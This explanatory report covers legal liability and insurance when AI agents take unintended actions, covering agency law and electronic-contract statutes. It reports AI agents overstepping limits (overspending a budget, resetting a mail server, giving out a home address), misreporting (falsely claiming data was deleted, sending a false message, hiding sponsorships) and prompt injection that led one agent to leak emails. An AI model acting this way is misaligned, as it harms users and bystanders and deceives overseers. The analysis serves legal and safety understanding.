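# Who pays when an AI agent does something its user never intended: liability and insurance

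## What can go wrong when an AI agent acts for someone, and what kinds of loss follow?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a person's goal. It chooses and carries out the steps, such as searching, buying or sending messages, without asking for approval of each one. People use AI agents to shop, book travel, answer mail and sell second-hand goods, and businesses use them to deal with customers and suppliers. Sometimes an AI agent takes an unintended action, meaning one that its user neither ordered nor would have approved, and somebody loses money, time or reputation as a result. Who bears that loss depends on liability law, which sets out when one person owes another compensation, and on insurance, where an insurer takes over certain losses in return for a premium.

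The word "agent" had a legal meaning before it was applied to software. In agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an agent is a person, such as a broker or an employee, who has certain duties and powers. Calling software an agent does not give it those duties or powers. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that in most current settings AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. Calling the broker a human agent and the software an AI agent is the safest way to avoid confusion.

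### How a user hands over a task

Older software executes the commands it is given, but an AI agent, according to Cheong and colleagues, chooses how to reach a goal that a human sets. A language model, the kind that powers a chatbot, reads the goal and produces a next step, such as opening a hotel's website. A surrounding program carries out that step and feeds the result back to the model as text, and the model then produces another step. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, describes this as running in a loop. The loop lets the software act while the user is doing something else.

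To start an agent, a user gives it a goal, some credentials and usually some limits. The credentials might be a saved card, a password or access to a mailbox. Veronica Rivera, who researches cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an AI agent is like giving someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that the risk depends on which keys. A spending cap can take two forms. The user can write "no more than $400" in the instruction, which the model should take into account but may not. Or the payment system can enforce the cap and refuse a charge of $401 whatever the model does.

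The user often sees little of what an AI agent does between receiving an instruction and finishing the task. Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user for decisions or to confirm a purchase, as Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* reports. Muse keeps a detailed activity log, so a careful user could reconstruct much of what it did. Asking the AI agent is less reliable. Cheong and colleagues recount a test in which an AI agent told a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory, when it had removed them from one file but still had them in the session it was working from.

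Asking users to approve each purchase at checkout closes part of this gap. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for AI agents that OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI expects to eventually let users delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, welcomes this change, arguing that software that needs approval every time is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". One in ten consumers already trust AI agents to complete transactions without their approval, according to an Accenture survey that Hale (2026) describes in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*.

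AI agents still make few purchases themselves. They placed about one order in 6,150, though over half of shoppers used AI to choose, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). Their orders are growing very fast from that small base. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that AI agents' orders on its merchant network over the Thanksgiving weekend were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. In banking, large-scale use of AI has so far been for advice. Over 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions and similar tasks, according to OpenAI's announcement of a personal finance feature, *ChatGPT 全新個人理財體驗* (2026).

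### A $400 room and a $1,900 suite

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a hotel for at most $400, and it books a non-refundable suite for $1,900. If the user stays in the suite, they lose the extra $1,500. If they refuse it and take a $400 room elsewhere, they spend $2,300 in total, which is $1,900 more than planned. A booking of this size is unusual for an AI agent but not extraordinary. Travel orders on Forter's network average $509, and 4% of all orders by AI agents exceed $1,000.

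In a worse variant, the AI agent also tries to get a discount by posting a false accusation about a hotel clerk.

| Party | Place in the story | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person or business for whom the AI agent acts | The $1,500 overspend, and perhaps a claim by the clerk |
| Provider | The company that builds the AI agent or offers it to users | Claims by the user, the hotel or the clerk |
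| Hotel | The counterparty, which deals with the AI agent | The $1,900 price, and a suite it could have sold to someone else |
| Card issuer or bank | Moves the money | A disputed charge |
| Clerk | A bystander, who never dealt with the AI agent | Reputation, possibly a job |
| Insurer | Has sold a policy to one of the others | Whatever the policy promises |

The hotel may not know that software made the booking. In the last full week of November, 80% of AI agents' orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the software fills in the forms much as a person would. If the hotel uses its own AI agent to sell rooms, it is also a deployer, a business that uses an AI agent to deal with its own customers, applicants or suppliers. Two programs can then negotiate with no human present. The provider may also be several companies. Cheong and colleagues describe a chain in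 which one firm trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds the product around it, so the user may have a contract with only one of them and little way to find out which one caused the problem.

### Five kinds of unintended action

Not every unwanted booking goes wrong in the same way. The hotel example can produce five kinds of unintended action:

1. A permitted but unwanted choice from a vague instruction: the user asks for "somewhere nice" without naming a price, and the AI agent takes the suite.
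2. Breach of an express limit: the user writes "at most $400" and the AI agent spends $1,900.
3. Manipulation by an outsider's text: a travel site carries a hidden line addressed to AI agents, with an instruction to choose the suite.
4. A false statement: the AI agent accuses the clerk of something the clerk did not do.
5. A harmful means to a permitted end: to secure the best rate, the AI agent reserves twenty rooms while it compares prices, and the hotel turns other guests away.

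Vague instructions probably cause the most everyday trouble. In the fall of 2026 the card network Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips led to something that suited the shopper (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Many of the agents misread preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. Shoppers can usually return a TV, but they can't get their money back for a non-refundable hotel suite.

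AI agents also miss limits that users state explicitly, which should be easier to follow than unstated ones. Cheong and colleagues review research which found that models lose track of a user's constraints more often as the constraints accumulate and the exchange gets longer, and that negotiating AI agents routinely broke the limits their users had set. Some of that work dates from 2024, and newer models very likely do better. Cheong and colleagues also cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading AI agents by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that accuracy had risen over the previous 18 months but reliability had improved less, so an AI agent that completed a task on one run could fail on the next. A series of successful bookings is therefore weaker evidence that the next one will succeed than it would be with a human assistant.

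Manipulation works because the model takes in the user's instruction and the hotel's web page as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell whose words it should follow. Computer scientists call the technique prompt injection. It need not be sophisticated. In one case from the same review, an AI agent handed over 124 emails containing such things as Social Security numbers and bank details after someone other than its owner described the request as urgent. The review also gives an example of harmful means, in which an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

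Real incidents do not always fit under one heading. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, as Sataua recounts. Robb knew nothing about it. The message was false, and giving out the address was a risky way to make a sale that Robb wanted. It is less clear whether Muse breached a limit. Soon afterwards, Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse might have overstepped its permissions or might have acted on authorization it already had. Robb and the buyer made amends, so no court had to resolve the matter.

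A court would have to determine what kind of failure occurred, because that affects who looks responsible. A user who never mentioned a price has a weak complaint against anyone, while a user who wrote "at most $400" can at least show that the software failed to follow a plain instruction. If a hidden instruction on a web page caused the damage, the obvious wrongdoer is whoever wrote it, and that person may be impossible to find.

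### Some law and some insurance

Most liability comes from contract or from tort. A contract is an agreement that courts enforce, and a party who breaks it generally owes the other side what the promise was worth. The user has a contract with the provider (the terms of service) and another with the card issuer. The user and the hotel will argue about whether they have one too. A tort is a wrong that gives the victim a claim without any agreement. Examples are careless driving and defamation, which is publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The clerk has no contract with the user or the provider, so he or she has to rely on tort.

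Claims over accidents usually allege negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm. For a surgeon or a broker, courts can use licensing rules, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases to decide what counts as reasonable care. Cheong and colleagues observe that nothing comparable exists for AI agents. A court can still examine human conduct, such as whether the provider tested the agent sensibly or the user gave it too much freedom.

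Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, and the standard examples are certain defective products and wild animals. Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of the relationship between the two, and it doesn't depend on the defendant's carelessness either. An employer is liable when a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, however well the employer chose and trained the driver. The driver is liable too, so the victim can sue both. An AI agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so a victim cannot sue it as they could the driver. Scholars disagree about whether the agent's provider should be liable as an employer would be. Cheong and colleagues think vicarious liability fits AI agents badly, because courts ask whether an employee was doing the job or pursuing a personal purpose, and software has no personal purposes.

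The $1,500 overspend is what lawyers call pure economic loss, a loss of money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts in the United States and England are reluctant to award damages for such losses for negligence alone, partly because one careless act could expose a defendant to claims with no clear limit. They tend to leave these losses to contract. This puts users at a disadvantage, because most mistakes a shopping agent can make cause this kind of loss.

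Contracts can also shift a loss after a court has decided who must pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. If the provider's terms require the user to indemnify it against outsiders' claims, and the clerk wins against the provider, the user may have to reimburse the provider.

First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, such as damage from a fire in the shop. Liability insurance, or third-party cover, pays when somebody else has a claim against the policyholder, and it commonly pays for the lawyers too. The clerk's claim calls for liability cover, but the overspend calls for first-party cover, so a business with an excellent liability policy may have no cover for the $1,500. Even a policy that covers such losses may have a deductible, the first part of each loss that the policyholder must bear, and this can easily exceed $1,500.

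### Several disputes from one booking

Wagman describes a case similar to the hotel booking, in which an AI agent with a $5,000 budget for a family vacation buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. Five parties might bear the loss: a user whose instruction was unclear, a provider whose model misunderstood it, a merchant whose own AI agent bargained harder, a platform that ranked the options, and a payment company that processed the charge. Wagman writes that no existing rule determines which of them bears it. The question is indeed unsettled, but a loss stays where it first falls until some rule moves it. In the hotel example it falls on the user, whose card has paid $1,900, and banks regard a purchase by an AI agent as one the user authorized, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* The user therefore has to find a rule that moves the loss to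 someone else. The clerk, whose loss is a damaged reputation, is in the same position.

Different rules decide who bears each loss, and success under one set does not guarantee success under another. Whether the booking binds the user to the hotel depends on how far an AI agent can commit the person it acts for. Card and banking rules also affect who absorbs the payment, so a card issuer might return the $1,900 while the hotel still has a good claim for the price. Who compensates the clerk depends on neither, since a valid booking does not make the accusation true. The terms of service and product and negligence law determine whether the user can recover the loss from the provider, which becomes pressing when the hotel and the bank have both refused. Whether an insurance policy pays depends on its wording and, for liability cover, also on whether the policyholder is liable. The same user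 could owe the hotel the full price, get nothing back from the bank or the provider, and hold a policy that pays the clerk's claim but none of the $1,500.

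## When does agency law bind a person to acts they did not approve?

If a human assistant had booked the $1,900 suite, American courts would apply the detailed rules of agency law to decide who pays. These rules quite often hold a person to a deal they never approved. Here the user is the principal (the person being represented), the assistant is the agent, and the hotel is the third party.

Most American agency law comes from state court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized them in its 2006 Restatement (Third) of Agency. The Restatement is not law, and parties can change many of its rules by contract, but Cheong and colleagues note that courts and legislatures widely treat it as an authoritative reference.

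### What the user told the assistant

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agency relationship begins when one person indicates that another is to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees. If a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for at most $400 and the assistant says "will do", they have formed this relationship. It is fiduciary, so the assistant must put the user's interests first.

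Actual authority is the power to act that the user gave the assistant, in words or by implication. It depends on what the assistant, when making the booking, reasonably believed the user wanted. An assistant who has been told "at most $400" cannot reasonably believe the user wants a $1,900 suite, so has no actual authority to book it. An assistant who honestly misreads the instruction has actual authority only if the misreading was also reasonable.

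An assistant's actual authority includes implied authority, the power to do what the assistant reasonably understands the job to involve, because nobody can spell out every detail of a task. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it in an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to pick the most expensive service, because the document was urgent and the boss hadn't said how to send it. They also cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas found that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transportation.

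By the same test, a $1,900 suite might count as "somewhere nice" for a user who always stays in suites, but almost certainly not for one who has never paid more than $200. An assistant in doubt may have a duty to ask. But a user who leaves the choice entirely to someone else must accept any reasonable one, even if they later regret it.

### What the hotel could believe

The user may still be bound to the hotel despite the $400 limit, because the hotel did not know about it. This could happen through apparent authority, which is the power to bind a person who led others to believe that power existed. Under section 2.03, the hotel must reasonably believe that the assistant may act for the user, and that belief must be traceable to something the user said or did, not just to the assistant's own assurance.

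*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a vice president of operations whose title, business card and email signature allow an outsider to assume that the vice president can sign a large contract. Suppose, similarly, that the user once told the hotel that the assistant handles their travel, and has paid for several earlier bookings. The hotel can then hold the user to the suite despite the private limit, unless the assistant mentioned that limit at the front desk. Riedl and Desai explain that without this rule, a principal could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, and outsiders would stop dealing with human agents.

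Estoppel covers people who never indicated that anyone could act for them. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces Section 2.05, which makes such a person liable if they intentionally or carelessly caused the hotel to believe the booking was made on their behalf, or if they knew of that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The hotel must also have acted on the belief to its detriment, for instance by turning away another guest. A user who learns that a neighbor is booking rooms in the user's name and does nothing could owe the hotel for the suite.

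Even if the assistant had no authority of any kind, the user can adopt the booking afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the user tells the hotel that the suite is fine, or checks in, the booking has the same effect as if the user had authorized it from the start. The user must know the important facts, so a guest who checks in believing that the room costs $400 has not ratified a price of $1,900. Ratification also covers the whole deal or none of it, so the user can't keep the suite and insist on paying $400.

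### What the assistant owes

A user who has to pay the hotel can seek compensation from the assistant. Under section 8.09, a human agent must stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions, a duty that Cheong and colleagues call obedience. Riedl and Desai apply this duty to an assistant who has a $100 limit for a courier job but spends $150. The assistant owes the extra $50. By the same reasoning, the assistant who booked the suite owes the user $1,500.

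A user who stays in the suite does not necessarily lose this claim. Ratification often releases the human agent from liability as well, but section 4.02 makes an exception where the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. A user who moves to a $400 room elsewhere has spent $1,900 too much and could try to claim all of it, but a court might well ask why the user didn't stay in the suite that was already paid for.

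An assistant who keeps to the budget can still breach other duties to the user. The duty of loyalty, in sections 8.01 to 8.05, forbids the assistant to take a secret commission from the hotel or use the user's private information for anyone else's benefit. Section 8.08 requires the care and competence normal for such work, so an assistant who fails to notice that a booking is non-refundable may be liable even if the price is within budget at $390. Section 8.11 also requires the assistant to tell the user facts that the user would want to know.

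The hotel may also have a claim against the assistant. Under section 6.10, a person who makes a contract for someone else implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If the user is not bound, the hotel can recover its loss from the assistant, including lost profit, unless it knew that the assistant had no authority. An assistant who books without mentioning the user becomes a party to the contract, because the hotel relied on nobody else. In return for these risks, a human agent who stays within actual authority can claim expenses and legal costs from the principal under section 8.14.

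Under these rules, the hotel can nearly always pursue someone for payment, because the assistant is usually liable for the suite if the user is not. The assistant may have little money, but at least has wages, savings and a job to lose.

### Is the software a tool or a representative?

Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, only persons can be principals or agents. The term covers individuals, organizations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations, and software can do neither. Powell states the same requirement, and Kleinberger (2011) adds that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary.

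According to a comment to section 1.04, a computer program is neither a principal nor an agent. The drafters wrote, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them," meaning tools. Under the same comment, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for its user as the failure of any other tool, even if neither the designer nor the user could have anticipated the malfunction.

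Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out two weaknesses in this comment. The words "at present" suggest that the rule could change with the technology. The drafters also relied on a single article from 2000 and mentioned none of the earlier scholars who argued the opposite. One of these, Fischer, proposed in 1997 that the law treat a computer like a human agent whenever a principal uses it like one. Kolt nevertheless describes the drafters' position as the apparent consensus.

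The choice between the two views affects what the user can argue:

| Situation | The AI agent is a tool | The law treats the AI agent like a human agent |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the $400 limit, and the hotel knows nothing of the limit | The user booked the suite and needs a defense from contract law, such as mistake | The user can plead that it exceeded its authority, though apparent authority may defeat the plea |
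| It breaks the limit, and the hotel knew of it | The user has a stronger defense of mistake | The booking does not bind the user |
| The user asked for "somewhere nice" | The booking binds the user | The booking binds the user if the choice was reasonable, or if apparent authority existed |

The tool view is harsher on the user, who may have to answer for everything the software does. The difference is limited, though, because the argument that the software exceeded its authority would often fail anyway. A user who gives it a name, a card and a hotel login has given the hotel good reason to accept the booking. Ordinary contract defenses and the statutes on electronic contracting can also still apply under the tool view.

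If the plea succeeded, the hotel would bear the loss and would have no assistant to sue. Kolt also quotes a warning that if liability depended on how closely people controlled their AI agents, they could escape it by not controlling them. The tool view avoids this problem because the user who chose and started the software remains liable, however loosely they supervised it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl warn that companies could use any theory that treats software as a person to avoid liability.

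### Who agreed, and who is in control?

An agency relationship begins when two people agree to it, and software cannot agree to anything. A user starts an AI agent much as they would start a car. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law cannot explain the relationship between a user and an AI agent, and they expect the provider's terms of service to govern it instead.

Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, offers the best reply. Agency law has always dealt with representatives who use their own judgment and sometimes act directly against instructions, as AI agents do and spreadsheets do not. Chopra and White therefore suggest a sliding scale, on which the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. Chesterman draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that agency law hinders the hardest cases, where software acts beyond the user's control, because it presumes that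 the AI system itself bears some responsibility.

Scherer's point seems strong on whether a booking binds the user. A court could ask whether the choice was within the user's instruction without deciding whether the software had consented to anything. The point is much weaker on the duties that a human agent owes, since somebody has to accept a duty before anyone can enforce it.

Control is a separate difficulty because several companies shape what an AI agent does, whereas a human assistant takes instructions from the user. Cheong and colleagues list the model's training, the hidden instructions that companies add to the user's request, the safety filters and the connected tools. The user can't see or change most of these. An AI agent can also start other AI agents to help it. A human agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency, and Kolt asks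 when an AI agent should be free to appoint one.

One solution is to treat the provider as the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* makes much the same case as Cheong and colleagues, using the example of a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts for new authors. Each author's agency relationship is with the company, which can consent, owe duties and pay damages. The company could not appoint the software as a subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable and must put the author's interests ahead of the company's.

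A travel company that offered to book hotels for a customer, and used an AI agent to do it, would fit this model well. A company that only supplies software for the user to run fits it less well. In both cases, the terms of service may reduce the company's duties. Licensing laws limit how far lawyers and financial advisers can reduce theirs, but no such laws cover most tasks that people give to AI agents.

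### Incomplete instructions

Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with what computer scientists call value alignment, the practice of training a model to act in line with human values where its instructions run out. Developers typically train the model on examples of preferred answers, then adjust it further based on how people or another model rate its output. They usually aim to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

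The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because both methods exist to deal with the fact that nobody can write a complete instruction, and both rely on a background sense of what the instruction was for. Riedl and Desai give the example of an AI agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. A sensible shopper would assume the user wanted a good price, but during a bird flu outbreak even a careful shopper might struggle to decide whether to pay more or come home without eggs.

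But a court judges one booking after it has gone wrong, and evidence of good alignment training across millions of tasks would not prove that this suite was within the user's instructions. A well-trained model can still make an unreasonable choice. The legal test also depends on what the assistant believed, and Kolt notes that researchers don't yet know how to establish what an AI agent "knows". Ayres and Balkin suggest using objective standards instead. A court could ask what a reasonable human assistant would have understood, without examining the software.

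Kolt worries about how much discretion users give AI agents. An agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months must decide for itself what to sell, to whom and by what methods. One remedy is to train agents to remain uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often. In the hotel example, one question about price would have prevented the loss. The drawback is that people delegate partly to avoid questions.

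### Divided loyalty

Suppose the AI agent stays within the $400 limit but books a $390 room instead of an identical $350 one because the first hotel pays the provider a commission. A human assistant who did this for a secret payment would breach the duty of loyalty and have to hand the money over. The user of an AI agent may never find out, and has no equivalent claim against the software.

An AI agent can be helpful and apparently harmless and still cost its user money by favoring someone else. Riedl and Desai consider this a gap in computer science. The gap comes partly from how models are designed. As of February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked instructions from the company and from developers above those from the user. Companies need some ranking of this kind for safety, but it also lets them tell an AI agent to prefer certain sellers.

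There is evidence that models will go along with this. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 models by Wu and colleagues, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Kolt agrees that human agents are usually disloyal out of self-interest, which mostly doesn't apply to software. But for-profit companies build the leading AI agents, and their interests may compete with the user's.

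Kolt wants the duty of loyalty built into both the design and the regulation of AI agents, and suggests that an AI agent might have to show how its actions serve the user. Riedl and Desai also want the duty built into the design. Cheong and colleagues object that an AI agent cannot be loyal to one person while several companies set its rules. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that an AI agent completely loyal to its user would be a "henchman", ready to carry out illegal orders.

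Riedl and Desai can answer the second objection because their version of loyalty, like a human agent's duty, does not extend to unlawful orders. The objection about competing companies is harder to answer. A provider that earns commissions has little reason to train its agent to disregard them, and Riedl and Desai rely mainly on voluntary good practice. They argue that good practice can help a provider in court, citing eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety and won a lawsuit brought by Tiffany over counterfeit goods. That may persuade some providers, but it gives the user with the $390 room no legal claim.

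The word "agent" may itself do harm. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, the comparison with human agents leads consumers to assume that the software owes them loyalty and will answer for its mistakes. AI agents that talk like assistants and are marketed as assistants encourage this assumption. A user who believes it may hand over more passwords and check the software's work less carefully. Desai and Riedl also worry about treating software as human. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, but would not apply it directly. Kolt, too, uses agency law to analyze AI agents and does not argue that courts should apply it to them. These scholars therefore disagree less about current agency law than about how much designers and lawmakers can usefully borrow from it.

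### No assets and nothing to fear

The human assistant's liability for the $1,500 compensates the user and gives the assistant a reason to be careful. Making an AI agent liable would do neither, because it cannot pay and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it.

Kolt examines three ways of controlling human agents and finds problems with applying each to AI agents. Incentives such as bonuses work only if the agent wants money. A developer could program software to value its own funds, but this would create the kind of conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they lack competence, which a bonus cannot fix. Monitoring is difficult because AI agents work fast, at large scale and sometimes in ways that people find hard to interpret. A second AI agent could monitor the first, but it might have the same flaws. It is also unclear how to punish software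 that has no property, freedom or reputation of its own.

Desai and Riedl reply that technical remedies work better than the human ones Kolt is looking for. A dishonest human assistant can hide an invoice, but a developer can make software record and report every step and leave it little room to disobey. Outside services can also limit what an agent does. Many programs deal with each other through an API, which accepts only certain requests in a certain form. A shop can use one to require proof of identity and payment before it accepts an order. Desai and Riedl think that with such controls, AI agents could stay within tighter limits than people do.

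This is a good answer to fears of uncontrolled software, but it helps less with the hotel booking. A payment check establishes that the user's card can cover $1,900, not that the user agreed to spend it. Riedl and Desai also expected AI agents to shop mostly through APIs, but OpenAI's first AI agent, Operator, clicks and types its way through a browser as a person would, according to Kolt. Riedl and Desai expect card issuers to reverse many mistaken purchases, but Kiplinger reported that banks treat purchases by AI agents as authorized. The technical control that would have helped most is a hard cap of $400 in the payment system, which somebody has to set.

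Sanctions can still work on the companies behind the software, which have money and reputations to lose and can retrain or withdraw a model. Cheong and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because when several companies are involved it is hard to prove which one caused a mistake. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that a provider under pressure might discard the logs that would reveal its fault, and that one sincerely trying to fix its model might not know how. These are reasons to expect imperfect deterrence, but deterrence is also imperfect in many other industries that courts hold liable.

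### What may a hotel assume about an AI agent?

Apparent authority depends on an outsider's reasonable belief that the agent has authority. With human agents, custom often supports that belief, since people know roughly what a purchasing manager or a travel assistant can do. An AI agent has no job title, and one user may let it spend $50 while another allows $5,000. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that the same instruction can produce different actions on different days, so outsiders cannot confidently infer what authority the software has.

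A hotel infers an AI assistant's authority from the user's conduct, not from the assistant's consistency. A saved card and a working login suggest that the user wanted the software to book something. They don't show whether the user set a limit, and a hotel that sells suites every day has no reason to question a booking for one. But a careful receptionist would question a human assistant who ordered twenty rooms in one guest's name, and a hotel that knows it is dealing with software has at least as much reason to check. A hotel that had hidden an instruction to AI agents on its web page could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the assistant had authority.

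Often the hotel doesn't know that software is involved. It believes the user is booking in person, so it has no view about anyone's authority. The rules for human agents who conceal their principals don't help either, because they make the human agent a party to the contract, and software cannot be one. It is simpler to treat the AI agent as the user's tool, which makes the booking the user's own.

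Riedl and Desai propose that AI agents disclose whom they act for. Their example is bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no one to charge, and it might have refused the booking had it known who was behind it. They also think that software could tell a seller the exact limits of its authority more reliably than a human agent would.

Telling the hotel about the user's $400 limit would protect the user, because the hotel could not then reasonably believe that the AI agent had authority to spend $1,900. But the hotel would also learn the most the user is willing to pay, which would weaken the user's position in negotiating for a room that might have cost $300.

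## Is a contract binding if only the software agreed to it?

If the AI agent is only the user's tool, the hotel has to show that software can make a contract and that this booking counts as the user's own act. American statutes from 1999 and 2000 make both fairly easy to show. The hotel does not have to prove that the user gave the agent authority or appeared to. The user has a better chance under the law of mistake, where the outcome depends heavily on what the hotel knew.

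### Contracts that nobody read

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, and in the 1990s it was unclear whether an order that no person had looked at could be either. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, allows such an order to be either. UETA is a model statute, so it has no force until a legislature enacts it. Every state except New York has done so, according to the law firm Proskauer.

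Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that a person uses to start or respond to a transaction without anyone reviewing each step. The definition covers a web shop that takes orders automatically, and almost certainly an AI agent too. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition with such programs in mind.

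Under Section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew of it or saw its terms, as when the user's AI agent books through the hotel's automated website. An electronic agent can also make a contract with an individual, such as a receptionist who answers its email. Either way, the user cannot escape the contract merely by pointing out that they never saw the price. The drafters explain in a comment that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

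Proskauer finds a weakness in that phrase. The drafters' typical case was a carmaker whose computer ordered parts within limits the carmaker had set, so the same business programmed and used the machine. An AI agent's user relies on a provider to program it, and the provider may want the agent to favor a commercial partner's hotels. Proskauer doubts that a small conflict of interest like this would free the user from the contract, but thinks a large one could raise harder questions in court.

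### Whose act was the booking?

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comment extends this to acts of the person's electronic agent, so nobody can attribute an order to the machine itself. The hotel can prove by any means that the booking was the user's act, such as by showing that it came through the user's password-protected account.

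One of the drafters' examples is a computer that orders goods when stock reaches a level its owner has chosen. That computer did what its owner wanted, whereas the AI agent spent $1,900 when instructed to spend $400. A user would still have only a weak argument that section 9 doesn't cover purchases beyond the instruction, because the drafters also wrote in their introduction that machines' actions bind the people who use them, whether or not a human reviewed the transaction.

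The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule but adds a condition. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". In states that have enacted UETA, state law generally applies instead of E-SIGN, so the condition matters most in New York, whose own statute on electronic signatures does not mention electronic agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the condition leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. Another firm, Proskauer, says a New York court without a precedent might consult UETA and its comments.

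Manipulation by an outsider is probably the best case for using that leeway. Suppose a hidden line of text on a travel site causes the AI agent to choose the suite. UETA's drafters accept that a person may deny a record by showing that a hacker intervened. That exception fits a stranger who books a room with a stolen password better than it fits this case, where the user's own software made the booking with the user's own card. The hidden line is more like a lie told to a human assistant. A court would probably attribute the booking to the user and then look at who wrote the line. If the hotel did, the user could have the contract set aside for fraud.

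### An error by the user, or by the user's software?

Section 10(2) of UETA gives individuals a way out of some mistaken transactions. The typical case is a guest who types 10 nights instead of 1 on a hotel's website, which books and charges at once. If the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, the guest can cancel, provided that on learning of the error the guest:

1. promptly tells the hotel about it and says that they did not intend to be bound;
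2. takes reasonable steps to return whatever they received, following the hotel's reasonable instructions; and
3. has not used it or benefited from it.

The conditions are strict because the drafters did not want customers to gain from their own errors. A guest who sleeps in the room loses the right to cancel. Delay can also end the right, because customers cannot cancel if what they received has changed in value and they can no longer properly give it back. A hotel booking, for example, is worth nothing once the night has passed. But no contract term can remove the right, and both the Illinois General Assembly's *Effect of change or error* (2021) and the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* keep the model law's conditions and its ban on contracting out.

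*From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, suggests that section 10(2) also helps a user whose own AI agent made the error. It describes the section as letting individuals avoid transactions that AI agents entered into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even if the error was their own. On this reading, the user could cancel the suite if nobody had asked them to confirm it. The Forum therefore recommends confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on the size of purchases.

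The wording of the statute suggests a narrower reading. It requires an error "made by the individual" in dealing with "the electronic agent of another ...". The user who wrote "at most $400" made no error and never dealt with the hotel's website. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws states explicitly in a comment that section 10(2) covers only human error, and that a mistake by an electronic agent is a "system error" that other rules must resolve.

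The narrower reading is very likely correct, though there is an argument for the broader one. Section 9 treats the software's acts as the user's acts, so perhaps its errors should be the user's errors too. It does seem unfair to identify the user with the software when the hotel wants its money but separate them when the user wants to cancel. However, the drafters considered machine errors and deliberately put them elsewhere. Their comments are not law, but courts often rely on them, and here they fit the text.

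Even the broader reading might not help the user. Section 10(2) is meant to make businesses that run automated systems build in safeguards, such as a screen that shows the order before the customer accepts it. A hotel website that showed the $1,900 price and required a final click arguably gave the user an opportunity to correct the error, even though software did the clicking. Whether the AI agent's provider also offered a confirmation prompt is a separate question, because section 10(2) concerns the other party's system.

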